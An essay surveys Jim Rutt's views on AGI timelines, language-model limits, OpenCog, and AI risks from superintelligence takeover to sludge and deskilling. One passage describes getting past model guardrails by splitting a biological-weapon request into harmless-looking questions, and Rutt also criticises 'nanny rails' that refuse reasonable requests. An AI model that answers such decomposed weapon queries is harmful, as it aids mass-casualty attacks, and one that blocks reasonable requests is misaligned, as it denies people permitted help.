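# Jim Rutt on AGI, AI risk and the metacrisis

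## Who Jim Rutt is and how he came to work with AI

Jim Rutt (11 December 1953 – 27 May 2026) was an American technology executive who ran Network Solutions, which managed .com, .net and .org internet addresses, during the dot-com boom. He later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico for complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts (traders in a market, ants in a colony) produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone. In 2019 he started The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast of long interviews with guests including AI researchers, philosophers and complexity scientists. By arguing with them, he developed his own views on when machines will match people, what risks that would bring and who should control the machines.

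Rutt came to AI from business and complexity science rather than from an AI laboratory, and much of his thinking about it draws on conclusions he reached before language models existed.

### From The Source to Santa Fe

Rutt grew up in the suburbs of Washington, DC. His father left school at 15 and became a policeman, and his mother left a Minnesota tenant farm at 14. Rutt earned a management degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1975 and spent years hitchhiking. Then, according to Audible's *Remembering Jim Rutt*, he "stumbled into the world's first consumer online service", The Source, which subscribers reached from home over a telephone line. The phrase "snail mail" for paper post goes back to Rutt in 1981. He had also been a phone hacker in the 1970s, though by his own account his real talent was talking people into things they weren't supposed to do.

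Rutt founded or helped to build six information and network companies, including The Source, First Call and Wall Street on Demand, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jim Rutt*. He then became the first chief technology officer of Thomson, the information group. (It appears as "Thomson-Reuters" in several biographies, but the two firms didn't merge until 2008.) Network Solutions hired him in 1999. He negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign, completed in 2000, and left in 2001, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*.

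Two changes of mind from these years matter for what follows. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, a February 2026 interview about his life, Rutt said the first came while he was a senior executive at a "multibillion dollar multinational", presumably Thomson. He decided that exponential growth on a finite planet could not end well, and that the economic system was driving it anyway, largely through advertising that manufactures needs and status. So when he looks at a dangerous technology, he tends to ask what the firms building it are competing for.

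The second came towards the end of his working life and during about ten years at Santa Fe. He was researcher in residence there from 2002 to 2004, studying financial markets and evolutionary AI, which breeds programs by variation and selection instead of having a person write them. He later became chairman and retired in 2012. At 14, he said, he had been a "naive Newtonian" who thought that anyone who knew the position and motion of every particle could predict the future forever. Complexity science changed his mind, and he came to believe that people are "grossly overconfident" about how much they know and can steer.

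In about 2005, Rutt first heard the argument that a superhuman machine might be dangerous. In 2009 he argued about it in person with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate.

### Game B and the multipolar trap

Rutt went from "complexity guy", his title for that chapter of his life, to "Game B guy". Game A is the name Rutt and his circle give to the present social and economic order, which they think runs on rivalry and pushes its harms onto others. Game B is their name for a comprehensive alternative, which is harder to describe. Jonathan Rowson's 2026 tribute, *howdy on the other side*, quotes the movement's wiki, which describes an "omni-win-win civilisation" as a flag on a hill and denies that Game B is an ideology. Rowson adds that Rutt saw Game B as the "fifth attractor", the only future worth having out of five, the others being neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism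 and collapse. A reader who knew Rutt replied to the tribute, recalling a roast where everyone wanted to know what Game B was, since it had to be "more than a meme". The reader had also seen drafts of essays in which Rutt meant to answer that question. Rutt was still working on a Game B book when he died.

The diagnosis is much more definite than the cure. It centers on the multipolar trap, a competition that pushes every party into a harmful action that perhaps none of them wants. Rutt gave an everyday example when the podcaster Vance Crowe interviewed him in March 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*. Commercial artists might all prefer to keep working by hand. But if one starts using Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, that artist can deliver faster and charge less. The others lose work until they adopt the program too, rely on the few clients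 who will pay for the old way, or leave the trade. This can happen even if nobody wishes anyone harm, and no single artist can stop it by refusing to use the program.

Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The example is mild, since the artists' customers get cheaper pictures. Rutt more often has in mind an arms race, in which both sides pay for weapons and neither is safer.

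The metacrisis is the larger claim that ecological, technological, political and cultural dangers share causes and worsen one another. Rutt attributes these dangers mainly to multipolar traps, in which businesses and nation states respond to each other's behaviour "by doing more and more bad stuff", as he told the philosopher Forrest Landry in April 2023 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*).

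### The show

Numbered episodes usually last about an hour and a half. Currents, a shorter series often about something a guest had just written, ran from 53 to 77 minutes an episode in the spring of 2023, according to the listings in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show*. In January 2026 Rutt added Worldviews, in which he asked guests how they see the universe and their place in it. Occasionally a friend interviewed him instead, and those episodes are among the best sources for his own opinions.

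*The Jim Rutt Show* covers AI among many other subjects. Of its 31 episodes between mid-May and mid-October 2025, roughly nine are mainly about AI, covering software development, schooling, work, alignment and extinction. Others from those months deal with a business book meant for reading on the toilet, permaculture, boxing and the new pope.

Guests came back, which makes the show a useful record of disagreement. Landry appeared twice within three weeks in the spring of 2023. Rowson and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach had each appeared four times by February 2026. Rowson remembers that Rutt prepared thoroughly and combined "deep scepticism and abiding curiosity" towards views he didn't share.

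The show publishes transcripts with warnings. The older ones carry a notice that neither Rutt nor the guest has revised them, and the recent ones are machine-generated. Some of the errors aren't trivial. In the transcript of the February 2026 interview about Rutt's life, the software swaps the speakers' names in places, so Rutt's account of his parents is attributed to his interviewer.

Little is documented about the show's audience size or its critics. Rutt said in 2024 that only about half of his listeners were in the United States. The show released more than 394 episodes between 2019 and 2025, according to *Jim Rutt*, an undated and not very reliable profile on me.sh. On Rutt's Substack, an October 2025 essay on the new religiosity got 107 likes and that month's interview about human extinction got six, though most listeners presumably use other platforms. The fullest accounts of his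 reception are tributes by former guests and friends, which are unlikely to include criticism.

He was also a guest on Plutopia, No Way Out and Liv Boeree's Win-Win podcast, among others. His June 2023 conversation with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), matters most here because Rutt spent much of it explaining what he was building.

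Rutt kept recording until shortly before his death. In early March 2026, before an interview, he mentioned that he was having trouble seeing straight. Doctors had found brain cancer at the end of the autumn and given him six to twelve months to live, and he asked his interviewer to leave the diagnosis out of the recording, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. The last two episodes came out after his death, on 28 May and 2 June.

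### The words he uses for AI

Rutt thinks of AI as a series of levels, which he described in an interview with Crowe. The lowest is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. For example, a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion but can't play checkers. Next come large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which are trained to predict the next piece of text. Rutt is inconsistent about what he calls them. At the start of the interview he called them "broad AI" because one technology does so many things with language and pictures, but a few minutes later he listed bomb recipes from ChatGPT among the dangers of narrow AI. So when he warns about narrow AI, he often means LLMs as well.

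Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as people across almost all human tasks. One test Rutt liked, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in a random American kitchen. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms people at every cognitive task, sometimes by a very wide margin.

Foom is a very fast climb from AGI to ASI. In Rutt's illustration, people ask a machine 1.1 times as smart as a human to design its replacement. The replacement is 1.3 times as smart as a human, and its successors are 2, 5, 100 and 1,000 times as smart. Believers in foom think this would take hours, days or perhaps a month or two, while believers in a slow takeoff think it would take years or even centuries. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Foom would leave very little time to correct a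 mistake in alignment.

Two other terms concern the nearer future. Rutt calls cheap machine-made content that people publish in bad faith, to capture attention or to mislead, the "flood of sludge". An info agent is a personal AI assistant that filters what reaches its user, so it could be a defence against the sludge.

### Building with language models

Rutt had noticed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model built to predict text, was doing more than parroting. GPT-4 prompted him to start working with AI. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, the day of his first conversation with Landry. When the two spoke again 17 days later, Rutt had already written four programs that used GPT-4's API, which lets a programmer's own software send requests to the model. He had had access to the API for only four days. He also had an idea for a scientific paper on reducing hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods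 that LLMs produce where their training data is thin.

The moment reminded him of personal computers in 1979 and 1980, when all sorts of things suddenly became possible and weren't hard. By June he was predicting to Greenberg that LLMs would be the biggest innovation since the PC, bigger than the internet or the smartphone, both of which he regarded as outgrowths of the PC. He had sold online services when PCs were new, so he was drawing on experience, but he had also done very well out of that earlier wave.

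Rutt tested models for hallucinations by asking each one for the ten most prominent guests on The Jim Rutt Show. He chose this question because the models knew only a little about him. With GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, about five of the ten names were people who had never been on the show. With GPT-4, nine were real guests, and sometimes all ten were. Greenberg asked ChatGPT the same question about his own podcast while they talked and got five real guests and five people who had never been on it, a couple of whom he had been planning to invite. One question about one podcast is a tiny sample, but the person asking knew every right answer.

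His main project was a tool for screenwriters. It is the clearest example of what he means by orchestration, which is ordinary software around an LLM that gives it tasks, passes it data and checks its output. He ran the prototype live for Greenberg. The user types a "hint" of a sentence or two; his was about a 19-year-old man, a 39-year-old married woman and the husband who kills them both. The software has the model expand the hint into a synopsis, then passes the synopsis back and tells it to write 16 scenes, each with a title and a short description. In the stages he was still planning, the writer would edit a scene's description, have the model lengthen it, and edit again before asking for dialogue and action. Characters would get scores from 1 to 10 on the Big Five personality traits, to shape how they talk.

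So the model answers a long series of small requests instead of writing a film, and the program or a person decides what to request next. The demonstration also showed why Rutt wanted a person involved. Several of the scene titles the model returned ("sense of sadness", "poignant conclusion") name a mood and could not be filmed as written.

By March 2024 the tool worked with 11 different models. Rutt told Crowe that, by his own estimates, it could produce the script of a two-hour film in about 20 hours, against "maybe 500 hours" by hand. He graded the tool's script as "low journeyman level", however, so part of the 25-fold time saving comes from accepting lower quality than a professional would produce in 500 hours. With no human involvement, he said, the program produced a script, but not a compelling one. Much of what he says about how far LLMs can go reflects this experience of a model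 that was very useful inside a larger system but mediocre on its own.

### The California Institute for Machine Consciousness

In June 2023 Rutt told Greenberg that he would probably put some of his own money into open-source language models, whose code and trained networks anyone can download and alter. That gave him a potential financial stake in open release, which he defends.

In June 2025 Rutt became chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which Bach had founded. That October he told Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, that the institute's goal was what every 14-year-old nerd wanted, "to make a computer wake up" (*EP 327*). He volunteered that the work, done wrong, might be "accelerating the road to everybody dies". By February 2026 he was chairman emeritus. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, he disclosed the post before questioning Bach and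 told listeners he considered Bach a colleague.

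## What Rutt thinks AGI requires, and when he expects it

Rutt explained AGI with two well-known tests and didn't fully trust either. He described the Turing test to Crowe on The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024. A judge chats by keyboard for 20 minutes with a person or a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can do no better than guess which it is. But the result depends heavily on the judge. Rutt told Bach in 2020 that GPT-2 wouldn't have fooled him for very long, though apparently it could fool some people (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 72*). A machine can also pass by sounding human, which turned out to be much easier than doing most of what humans do. By October 2025 Rutt was citing the test to Soares as an example of "the wrong target".

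A machine can't pass Wozniak's coffee test by conversation alone. A person in a strange kitchen looks in a few likely places, narrows the search quickly and finds the coffee, and in March 2024 Rutt thought no robot in the field was close to managing that. But a brilliant machine could fail the test just because it lacked decent hands. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, from July 2019, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that every available robot falls short in manipulation, mobility, perception or battery life, and that nobody has paid to combine the best parts of each. A machine might also pass after heavy training on kitchens and still be useless at physics. In October 2022, Rutt and Goertzel discussed whether common tasks need general intelligence at all (The Jim Rutt Show, *Currents 072*, 2022).

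In the 2020 conversation with Bach, Rutt set a standard that is much harder to fake than small talk. He wanted a machine that could read every paper and textbook in cognitive science, then work out what the field was missing and which theories or experiments it needed. He doubted that GPT-4, which didn't exist yet, could do it. He was still applying a similar standard in 2025, when the answer to whether AI could meet it had begun to change.

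Rutt didn't doubt that machines could eventually reach general intelligence, because he thought human intelligence was quite limited. Our working memory holds only a handful of items, which limits how deeply we can nest one idea inside another, and our long-term memory is unreliable. Animals seldom evolve more ability than they need, so Rutt guessed that humans had only just reached general intelligence and were about as stupid as a generally intelligent creature could be.

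### What language models lack

Rutt's doubts about LLMs concern how they are built. An LLM is a feed-forward network. It converts text to numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Within a single pass, later layers can't send information back to earlier ones. On Clearer Thinking in June 2023, Rutt told Greenberg that these networks have no logic, don't change themselves, and have no internal loops beyond some tiny local ones. He compared an LLM to Broca's region, the part of the human brain that produces speech. On this view, an LLM handles language, and an intelligent system would need other parts too.

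In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Rutt was already bothered that he rarely saw deep learning projects use feedback from higher levels of processing to lower ones. He pointed out to Goertzel that in people and animals, clues flow from the higher levels of the mind back to the senses. For example, someone trying to identify a blurry object uses the rest of the scene to judge which objects are likely.

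LLMs also don't learn from ordinary use, because the numbers inside them change only during training. If a user corrects an LLM on Monday, it won't remember the correction on Tuesday unless other software stores it and feeds it back in. In early 2026 Rutt called LLMs "entirely static" and described the memory features of chatbots as "little cheats on the side". This memory is part of what he calls orchestration.

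He also doubted that size alone would make up for these gaps. In June 2023 he estimated that each recent step in the GPT series had taken about eight times the resources and made the model two or two and a half times as capable. Three more such steps would take 512 times the resources and make the model roughly 8 to 16 times as capable. At some point, he said, you'd have to turn the whole Earth into one large computer. His figures for each step are guesses, since OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, and "capability" has no agreed unit.

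Soares had heard similar arguments before and thought they had a poor record. People used to say that an LLM could never play chess above a rating of 1,000, roughly a novice's level, and then GPT-4 did. He also argued that a big enough feed-forward network can imitate a good deal of looping, and that people don't loop forever either. More importantly, he said, reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps and read it back as they go, which gives the whole system a loop even though the network has none.

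This is a good answer to the complaint about one-way networks but a weaker one to the complaint about learning, because the chain of steps disappears when the task ends unless somebody saves it.

Rutt had also suggested to Soares that LLMs might be "stochastic parrots", producing roughly the average of what a human would have said. Soares replied with the example of a doctor's note recording that a patient received a millilitre of epinephrine, and what happened next. The doctor only had to observe the result and write it down, but a model predicting the next word has to know what epinephrine is and whether a millilitre is a lot. So predicting a text can take more understanding than writing it, and training on human writing doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability. That seems right, but it doesn't show how close a real LLM gets to perfect prediction, and Soares agreed that today's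 models are nowhere near it.

Rutt and Soares disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Soares's best guess was also that current LLMs, even with reasoning, wouldn't reach AGI. He thought one more idea within deep learning might be enough, while Rutt was drawn to a different tradition.

### What Bach would add

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, from early 2023, Rutt divides the field into people who expect bigger versions of existing models to reach AGI and people who think something is missing. He puts the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Goertzel in the second camp, which calls for reasoning, logic and models of the world. Marcus had already argued for hybrid systems in an earlier episode, *EP25 Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* (2019).

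Bach refused to side with either the critics of scaling or its supporters. At a workshop he had organised in Monterey, critics brought long lists of missing abilities, and supporters said that more training would make each problem disappear. He told Rutt that no counter-argument had held up. He found current methods "brutalist" and very unlike a mind, but he didn't think this proved they would fail.

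Rutt's own view was that models should learn continuously, including from their own thoughts, as people do when they draw a conclusion and reason from it the next day. They should also be able to run experiments, which requires some connection to the world outside the text. And he wanted them to learn far more efficiently, since no human could sit in a dark room and discover the structure of the world from 800 million pictures.

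He thought engineers could work around much of this. To learn continuously, the system could store new facts in a database during the day and consult it before answering. When the database grew too large, the operators would stop the system overnight, train the model on the stored facts, and start again with an empty database. Bach suspected that human sleep does something similar, because people seldom accept a really new idea in one sitting. A model could also learn to use a computer algebra program for arithmetic, which Rutt later complained ChatGPT did worse than a "semi-talented fifth grader".

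Rutt's best counterargument drew on the work of Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher who studies open-ended search, meaning exploration without a fixed goal. Rutt contrasted this with LLMs, which find regularities in existing text and didn't yet seem able to search outside it. Bach replied that when DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, is asked for an ultrasound of a dragon egg, it produces something like a prenatal scan with a plausible dragon embryo in it, even though that picture wasn't in its training data. With enough data, he argued, filling in gaps and going beyond the data may become the same thing. Rutt partly agreed, saying that people who dismiss the models overrate human creativity, which also works by recombining what is already in our heads.

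But a dragon egg is still a combination of two familiar things. Stanley was asking about search, and one striking picture isn't enough to show whether a model can find a direction nobody has described.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's proposal is OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build the missing parts and make them work together. Rutt had experimented with it. Goertzel explained the design in the July 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show.

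The central component is the Atomspace, a large network of knowledge held in the computer's memory. Its nodes stand for things or ideas, and its links stand for relations between them. It is a weighted, labelled hypergraph, which means that one link can join more than two nodes, and nodes and links carry numbers. Some numbers record how likely a statement is to be true, and others record how much attention it currently deserves.

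Several programs then read and rewrite this network at the same time:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks draw uncertain conclusions from what the network already contains.
- MOSES uses evolutionary AI to breed small programs, which it stores as parts of the network.
- Economic Attention Networks spread attention from node to node, so that the system concentrates on what matters now.
- Deep neural networks recognise patterns in images, sound or text and add nodes for what they find.

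When a neural network in OpenCog can't identify an object in a video, the other programs can use its partial results to help. The logic engine might offer an analogy with something already known, or the evolutionary program might generate new candidates. The neural network can also help when the logic engine gets stuck. In a conventional modular design, the network would only return its best guess. Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy, and it depends on all the programs sharing one store of knowledge and exchanging probabilities. Rutt liked it because it let thought and perception influence each other, which he found lacking in deep learning.

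Goertzel and Rutt discussed the main changes in the successor, Hyperon, on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (January 2024). The Atomspace can spread over many machines. It becomes a metagraph, in which links can connect other links as well as nodes, so the system can represent statements about its own statements. Hyperon also has its own programming language, MeTTa. To run at scale, Hyperon has to convert knowledge stated as facts into procedures that a computer can execute quickly, and back again.

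In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 211 Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel said that LLMs wouldn't lead to AGI by themselves but might be useful in getting there. OpenAI's approach makes the LLM the hub, which calls on other systems for pictures or calculations, whereas in Hyperon the metagraph is the hub and LLMs feed into it. Rutt expected something similar, telling Greenberg that the next big step would be to combine LLMs with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules, and with evolutionary AI.

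The design is appealing and answers real complaints. But in 2019 Goertzel predicted that mixtures of neural networks and logic would be "very big" within three or four years, because deep networks in their existing form would reach their limits. That prediction held up badly, since ChatGPT, released three years later, was a deep network with no logic engine.

### A thousand cores

Rutt told Soares that his attraction to symbolic AI was supported by a back-of-the-envelope calculation he and Goertzel did in 2015 or 2016. They concluded that a symbolic system could probably run at human level on about a thousand processor cores, using less than a megawatt of power. The estimate depended on growing the system, since nobody could write it by hand. Rutt thought brute-force LLMs would need gigawatts for even low-end AGI.

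Rutt had given Bach a different account in 2020. He said then that the hardware needed depended on the right level of representation, a lesson he took from evolutionary computing. $20,000 of hardware wouldn't be enough if a machine had to imitate every neuron, but if it could work purely with symbols, about ten computers costing $5,000 in all would probably do. His best guess was a messy hybrid needing the equivalent of a thousand powerful desktop computers, or about $1 million of hardware. He said Goertzel considered that high but plausible as an upper limit.

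A thousand desktops is several times as much hardware as a thousand cores, and in 2020 the figure was for a hybrid system rather than a symbolic one. The power figure fits the earlier version better, since a thousand desktops would draw several hundred kilowatts and a thousand cores might need only about ten. Rutt may have been remembering two separate calculations, or one may have changed over the years.

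Either way, the estimate is for running a mind once somebody has the right design, and is little guide to how hard that design is to find. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power, so the idea isn't absurd. But nobody has built the system, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the condition "if it could be grown".

### Intelligence and consciousness

Rutt thought people constantly confused intelligence with consciousness, when a system can be very intelligent without being conscious at all. He told Bach in early 2026 that even a bacterium has an implicit model of its world, since it moves towards glucose and away from acid, yet probably has no experience. He said a Waymo self-driving car was about five times better than a human driver within its mapped area, but not conscious in the slightest.

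Bach objected that a Waymo doesn't learn new skills as it drives; engineers train it in batches beforehand. He cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence lies in acquiring a skill, not in using it. Rutt then suggested that online learning (learning during use) might separate intelligence from non-intelligence. That would have ruled out LLMs as well as the car he had just called highly intelligent. He seems to have been trying the idea out, and he didn't settle on it.

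Rutt followed the philosopher John Searle in comparing consciousness to digestion, a process that involves the teeth, stomach, liver and more, and that no single part carries out. Industrial digesters do a similar job by different means, and Rutt thought a machine might likewise have something analogous to human consciousness but not identical to it. He suspected that human consciousness depends on how memories over different spans of time connect. Goertzel, who believes that everything has some spark of experience, thought this left out the basic question.

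Bach describes consciousness more mechanically, as the mind's real-time model of its own attention, and thinks its function is to make the mind coherent. By 2026 he was comparing consciousness to the procedure computers on a blockchain use to agree on who owns each token. Each brain region handles part of the picture, and the regions have to settle on one version. A Waymo doesn't need this, because its training has already forced the parts to agree.

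Rutt told Bach in early 2023 that the real risk comes with giving advanced AI "volition, agency or something like consciousness". Intelligence without volition is a capable tool, but he thought combining the two makes extreme scenarios more likely, such as the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips.

Rutt's list combines things he treats separately elsewhere. A paperclip maximiser needs to pursue a goal persistently, but it doesn't need to feel anything. Soares illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It defends its queen, and in that sense "wants" to keep her, but it has no inner life. Bach also thought a machine might never need consciousness like ours. So Rutt's argument holds for agency, but it's not clear that consciousness adds to the danger unless it also makes a system better at pursuing its own goals.

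### The forecasts

Rutt was slow to commit to a date. In July 2019 he asked Goertzel for one, and Goertzel said "five to 30 years". Rutt gave no date himself, but named real language understanding as one of the biggest barriers. In 2020 he told Bach that AGI could be five years away or "a hundred years or more". The range was wide partly because it depended on the definition of AGI. He thought matching every human faculty might take a century, while machines had already surpassed people at some narrow tasks.

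LLMs then removed much of the barrier he had named. By early 2023 he was saying that narrow AI might already be close to AGI. He gave his clearest forecast in March 2024, when he told Crowe that he doubted the predictions of three to five years and would guess 10 to 20, which means 2034 to 2044.

In October 2025 he gave Soares a condition instead. He was still an LLM sceptic and would make a pretty good bet that LLMs wouldn't reach AGI, but he wouldn't "bet the house". The night before the interview he had seen a possible way through for them, which he called a keyhole. Their developers wanted them to handle language, and few expected them to write good code. Now the models were beginning to reason about scientific theory as well. Rutt often tested them on this and noticed a jump in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Pro began to work like a middling PhD student under his direction.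 Before that, models were "not even close". The next level would be a junior professor capable of original science. A model that had reached that level and could also code might help to find a better architecture, perhaps even the one that would make Goertzel's thousand cores enough.

So LLMs could fall short of AGI and still lead to it. Soares said this was close to his own main expectation. He couldn't rule out AGI within a year or two, but thought it might also require three new ideas that take six years each. The August jump was one man's impression, based on questions he chose himself, but it concerned almost exactly the task he had expected GPT-4 to fail.

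## The dangers Rutt distinguishes, and why he ties them to the metacrisis

Most of the dangers Rutt lists could arrive without AGI. He first sorted them at the end of March 2023, in his second conversation with Landry on The Jim Rutt Show (*Forrest Landry Part 2*). He proposed three groups because he thought the press was muddling the dangers.

Rutt distinguished three groups of dangers. The first is takeover by a superintelligence, a risk he named after Yudkowsky. The second is people doing harm with narrow AI. His main example was China, where he thought existing technology could keep track of everyone and send a policeman to harass anyone with a 25% chance of joining a demonstration. He also worried about advertising copy so persuasive that people couldn't resist it, though he didn't know whether that was possible. The third can arise without a superintelligence or anyone intending harm,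 if AI speeds up the multipolar traps that businesses and states are already caught in. Landry preferred to count this as part of the second group.

By the time of his Clearer Thinking interview with Greenberg, published that June, Rutt had expanded the three groups into six risks. He added the risk that people will gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer make them. He also included Landry's idea, which he doubted, that data centers, chip factories and power plants will crowd out living things over a century or more. The sixth risk was that software would come between people and leave them further removed from reality. When Greenberg asked about concentrated power, Rutt improvised a seventh, that a company that learned to produce films, books and TikToks better than anyone else might take over the whole industry.

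### The list of March 2024

A year later he went through a longer list in The Jim Rutt Show's *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*. He numbered only some of the items, took them out of order, and said near the end that he had "snuck one in" and now had nine. Eight are easy to pick out:

- takeover by a superintelligence;
- deliberate misuse of narrow AI, including surveillance, propaganda, scams and help with weapons;
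- the loss of human skills;
- unemployment and growing inequality;
- the flood of sludge;
- "epistemological decay", a society's declining ability to tell what is true;
- the acceleration of Game A;
- government that can't cope with the rest.

Rutt admitted that the list wasn't as clear as it could be. Propaganda is a misuse of narrow AI, a kind of sludge, and a cause of epistemological decay. Weak government is an older problem that AI makes more dangerous. Living at a further remove from reality, which he had put "pretty high" in 2023, is no longer on the list.

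He was most practical about misuse, because it was already happening. He described a scam in which an employee wired $5 million after a video call with a fake version of his chief financial officer, and he advised families to agree on a code word. He had less faith in the guardrails companies put on their models. Someone who wants a biological weapon can split the problem into questions that look harmless, then combine the answers by hand. To stop this, a company would have to foresee every dangerous combination of materials and techniques, which Rutt compared to predicting ChatGPT from the first microprocessor. He gave the companies some credit for trying, but complained about "nanny rails" that block reasonable requests.

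### Skills people stop learning

Rutt's best example of a lost skill is mental arithmetic. He saw harm in losing it, even though a calculator costs less than a dollar, because he had noticed that younger people were also less able to estimate the rough size of an effect. That made it harder to settle in conversation whether something mattered. He feared that writing would go the same way. Someone who always gets an outline from an LLM may lose the ability to break a complicated idea into steps, and without it they may not be able to think about complicated ideas at all.

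Rutt and Crowe offered anecdotal evidence. Crowe had once tried to go a month without GPS maps and couldn't find anything in a town where he had lived for five years. Rutt wasn't sure anyone could measure the wider effect, though he wondered whether the quality of patents might fall. Some heavy users of AI take precautions. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about working with AI, told WBUR (2025) that he doesn't ask it for an outline or a draft before he starts writing, because the "messy process" of figuring things out has to be his own.

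Zak Stein, a writer on education, distinguished enhancements from prosthetics in a May 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*. An enhancement leaves people more capable after they put the tool away, and a prosthetic doesn't. Someone who lifts weights while taking creatine, a muscle-building supplement, keeps the muscle after stopping, but someone who lifts in a powered exoskeleton gains nothing. A pocket spell checker was an enhancement for Stein, who is dyslexic, when he was a boy. He also distinguished losing a skill from never having had it. A veteran programmer and a beginner may get the same program out of ChatGPT, but only the veteran can work without it.

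In 2013 Rutt had insisted on learning to fly without GPS, so he had some sympathy with this. But he pointed out that programmers have always given up skills as their tools improved. In 1984 he wouldn't hire a PC programmer who couldn't find the mistakes in the output of a compiler, the software that translates code for the machine. Almost nobody building a website today needs to do that. He and Stein agreed that the hard question is which skills to keep, and neither had a general rule for deciding.

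Stein worried most about children. Parents and teachers have limited attention, so a child learns that getting it means something. A chatbot offers an unlimited imitation of that attention. Rutt called this probably the most important new idea in the conversation, since the hours a child spends with a machine quite possibly replace hours with people.

Rutt still argued for AI tutors, saying that many parents and teachers are bad at teaching and that software could give every child a copy of the best teacher. He added that if an AI tutor improves a child's chances of getting into Princeton, ambitious parents will sign up and the rest will have to follow. Stein replied that technology companies had already harmed children with social media and hadn't earned the benefit of the doubt. He cited research by OpenAI and MIT that linked long use of chatbots to loneliness. That link is hard to interpret,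 as Stein acknowledged, because lonely people also turn to chatbots. Rutt said at the end that Stein had changed his perspective "a bit".

### Work and inequality

Rutt thought AI was more likely to widen the gap in incomes than to cause mass unemployment. He reminded Crowe that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes had expected most people to work no more than 15 hours a week within a century. US unemployment had just stayed below 4% for more than two years, for the first time since the 1960s. Rutt thought it likely that people who work with words would gain and people who work with their hands would keep losing ground, as they had since about 1975.

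This is an odd bet, because LLMs are better at work with words than at anything else. Some of his own examples count against it. He had told Greenberg that GPT-4 would take over much of customer service, and in 2025 he told Stein that programmers who wouldn't use AI tools should "learn welding or something". In March 2024 he reckoned that ChatGPT made him at least three times as fast at writing software. By May 2025 he put it at seven times, and a programmer he mentored claimed 30 for himself. If one programmer can do the work of seven, demand for software has to grow sevenfold to keep all seven employed. It might grow a lot, since, as Rutt noted, cheaper software makes it worthwhile to automate more jobs.

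In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, which is a reason to expect plenty of paid work. His nightmare scenario involves mediocre AI, not superintelligence. If Jones is right, and many of the bottlenecks are in physical work, as Wozniak's coffee test suggests, the gap Rutt expected to widen would narrow.

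Rutt also worried about what the remaining jobs would be like. A blacksmith in 1780 made a whole nail from raw iron. In a nail factory, one worker cut the wire and another put the point on it, which was much cheaper but much less satisfying. Marx called the result alienation. Rutt thought the same could happen to office work, perhaps faster, if AI does most of the detailed work and people only hand it tasks.

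### Sludge and the info agent

A typical piece of sludge is a recipe page that never gives the recipe but holds readers' attention long enough to show them a few advertisements. LLMs make such pages much cheaper to produce, and the same methods can spread conspiracy theories and disinformation. Companies then collect the sludge along with other text to train the next models, which may make those models worse.

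Rutt's answer was the info agent, which would receive everything from a user's feeds first. It would throw out the sludge, summarise the rest, and deliberately include a few things outside the user's known interests. He modelled it on the spam filter. In the mid-1990s sending email became so cheap that a fraud could be profitable with one reply in 100,000, and for a while it looked as if spam might make email unusable. Then filters that statistically analysed the words of a message got much better at recognising spam. Spammers and filter developers have been in an arms race ever since, but email has remained usable.

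He also thought that good filters would make sludge less profitable to produce. If an item costs one cent to make and only 1% of items get through the filter, each one that reaches a reader has to earn a dollar to break even, instead of the cent it would need without a filter.

That works as long as the cost of making sludge stays the same, but LLMs are lowering it. If an item costs a hundredth of a cent, the one that gets through only has to earn a cent again, so the filter has to improve faster than production gets cheaper. The calculation also applies only to people who need to make money. A government or political campaign can run propaganda at a loss, so the filter's economics protect least against the kind of sludge Rutt found most dangerous.

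His timing was too optimistic. In spring 2023 he told the builder of a small social network that its most advanced users would want to plug in their own agents within 90 days. Soon afterwards he revised his forecast to examples within six months and widespread use in about two years. In March 2024 he was still describing info agents as a future technology and urging young entrepreneurs to build them. When the two years ended in 2025, most people were still scrolling through feeds themselves.

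One obstacle is commercial, because an agent can strip out the advertisements that pay for the platforms. Rutt welcomed that, since he thought advertising was close to the root of most of the evil online. He estimated that Twitter, before Elon Musk bought it, had earned about a dollar a month from each active user, and Reddit about 25 cents, so a small subscription could replace the advertising. But the platforms decide who can access their data and on what terms, and they may prefer to keep the advertisements.

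A bigger objection is that whoever runs the filter gains power over the people who rely on it. Stein uses the term "epistemic capture" for when people come to depend on one supplier for what they know, and the supplier can change what they get. He wants systems that provably act in the user's interest. Rutt by then thought the best research tools were almost perfect, but he conceded that they could become corrupt at any time.

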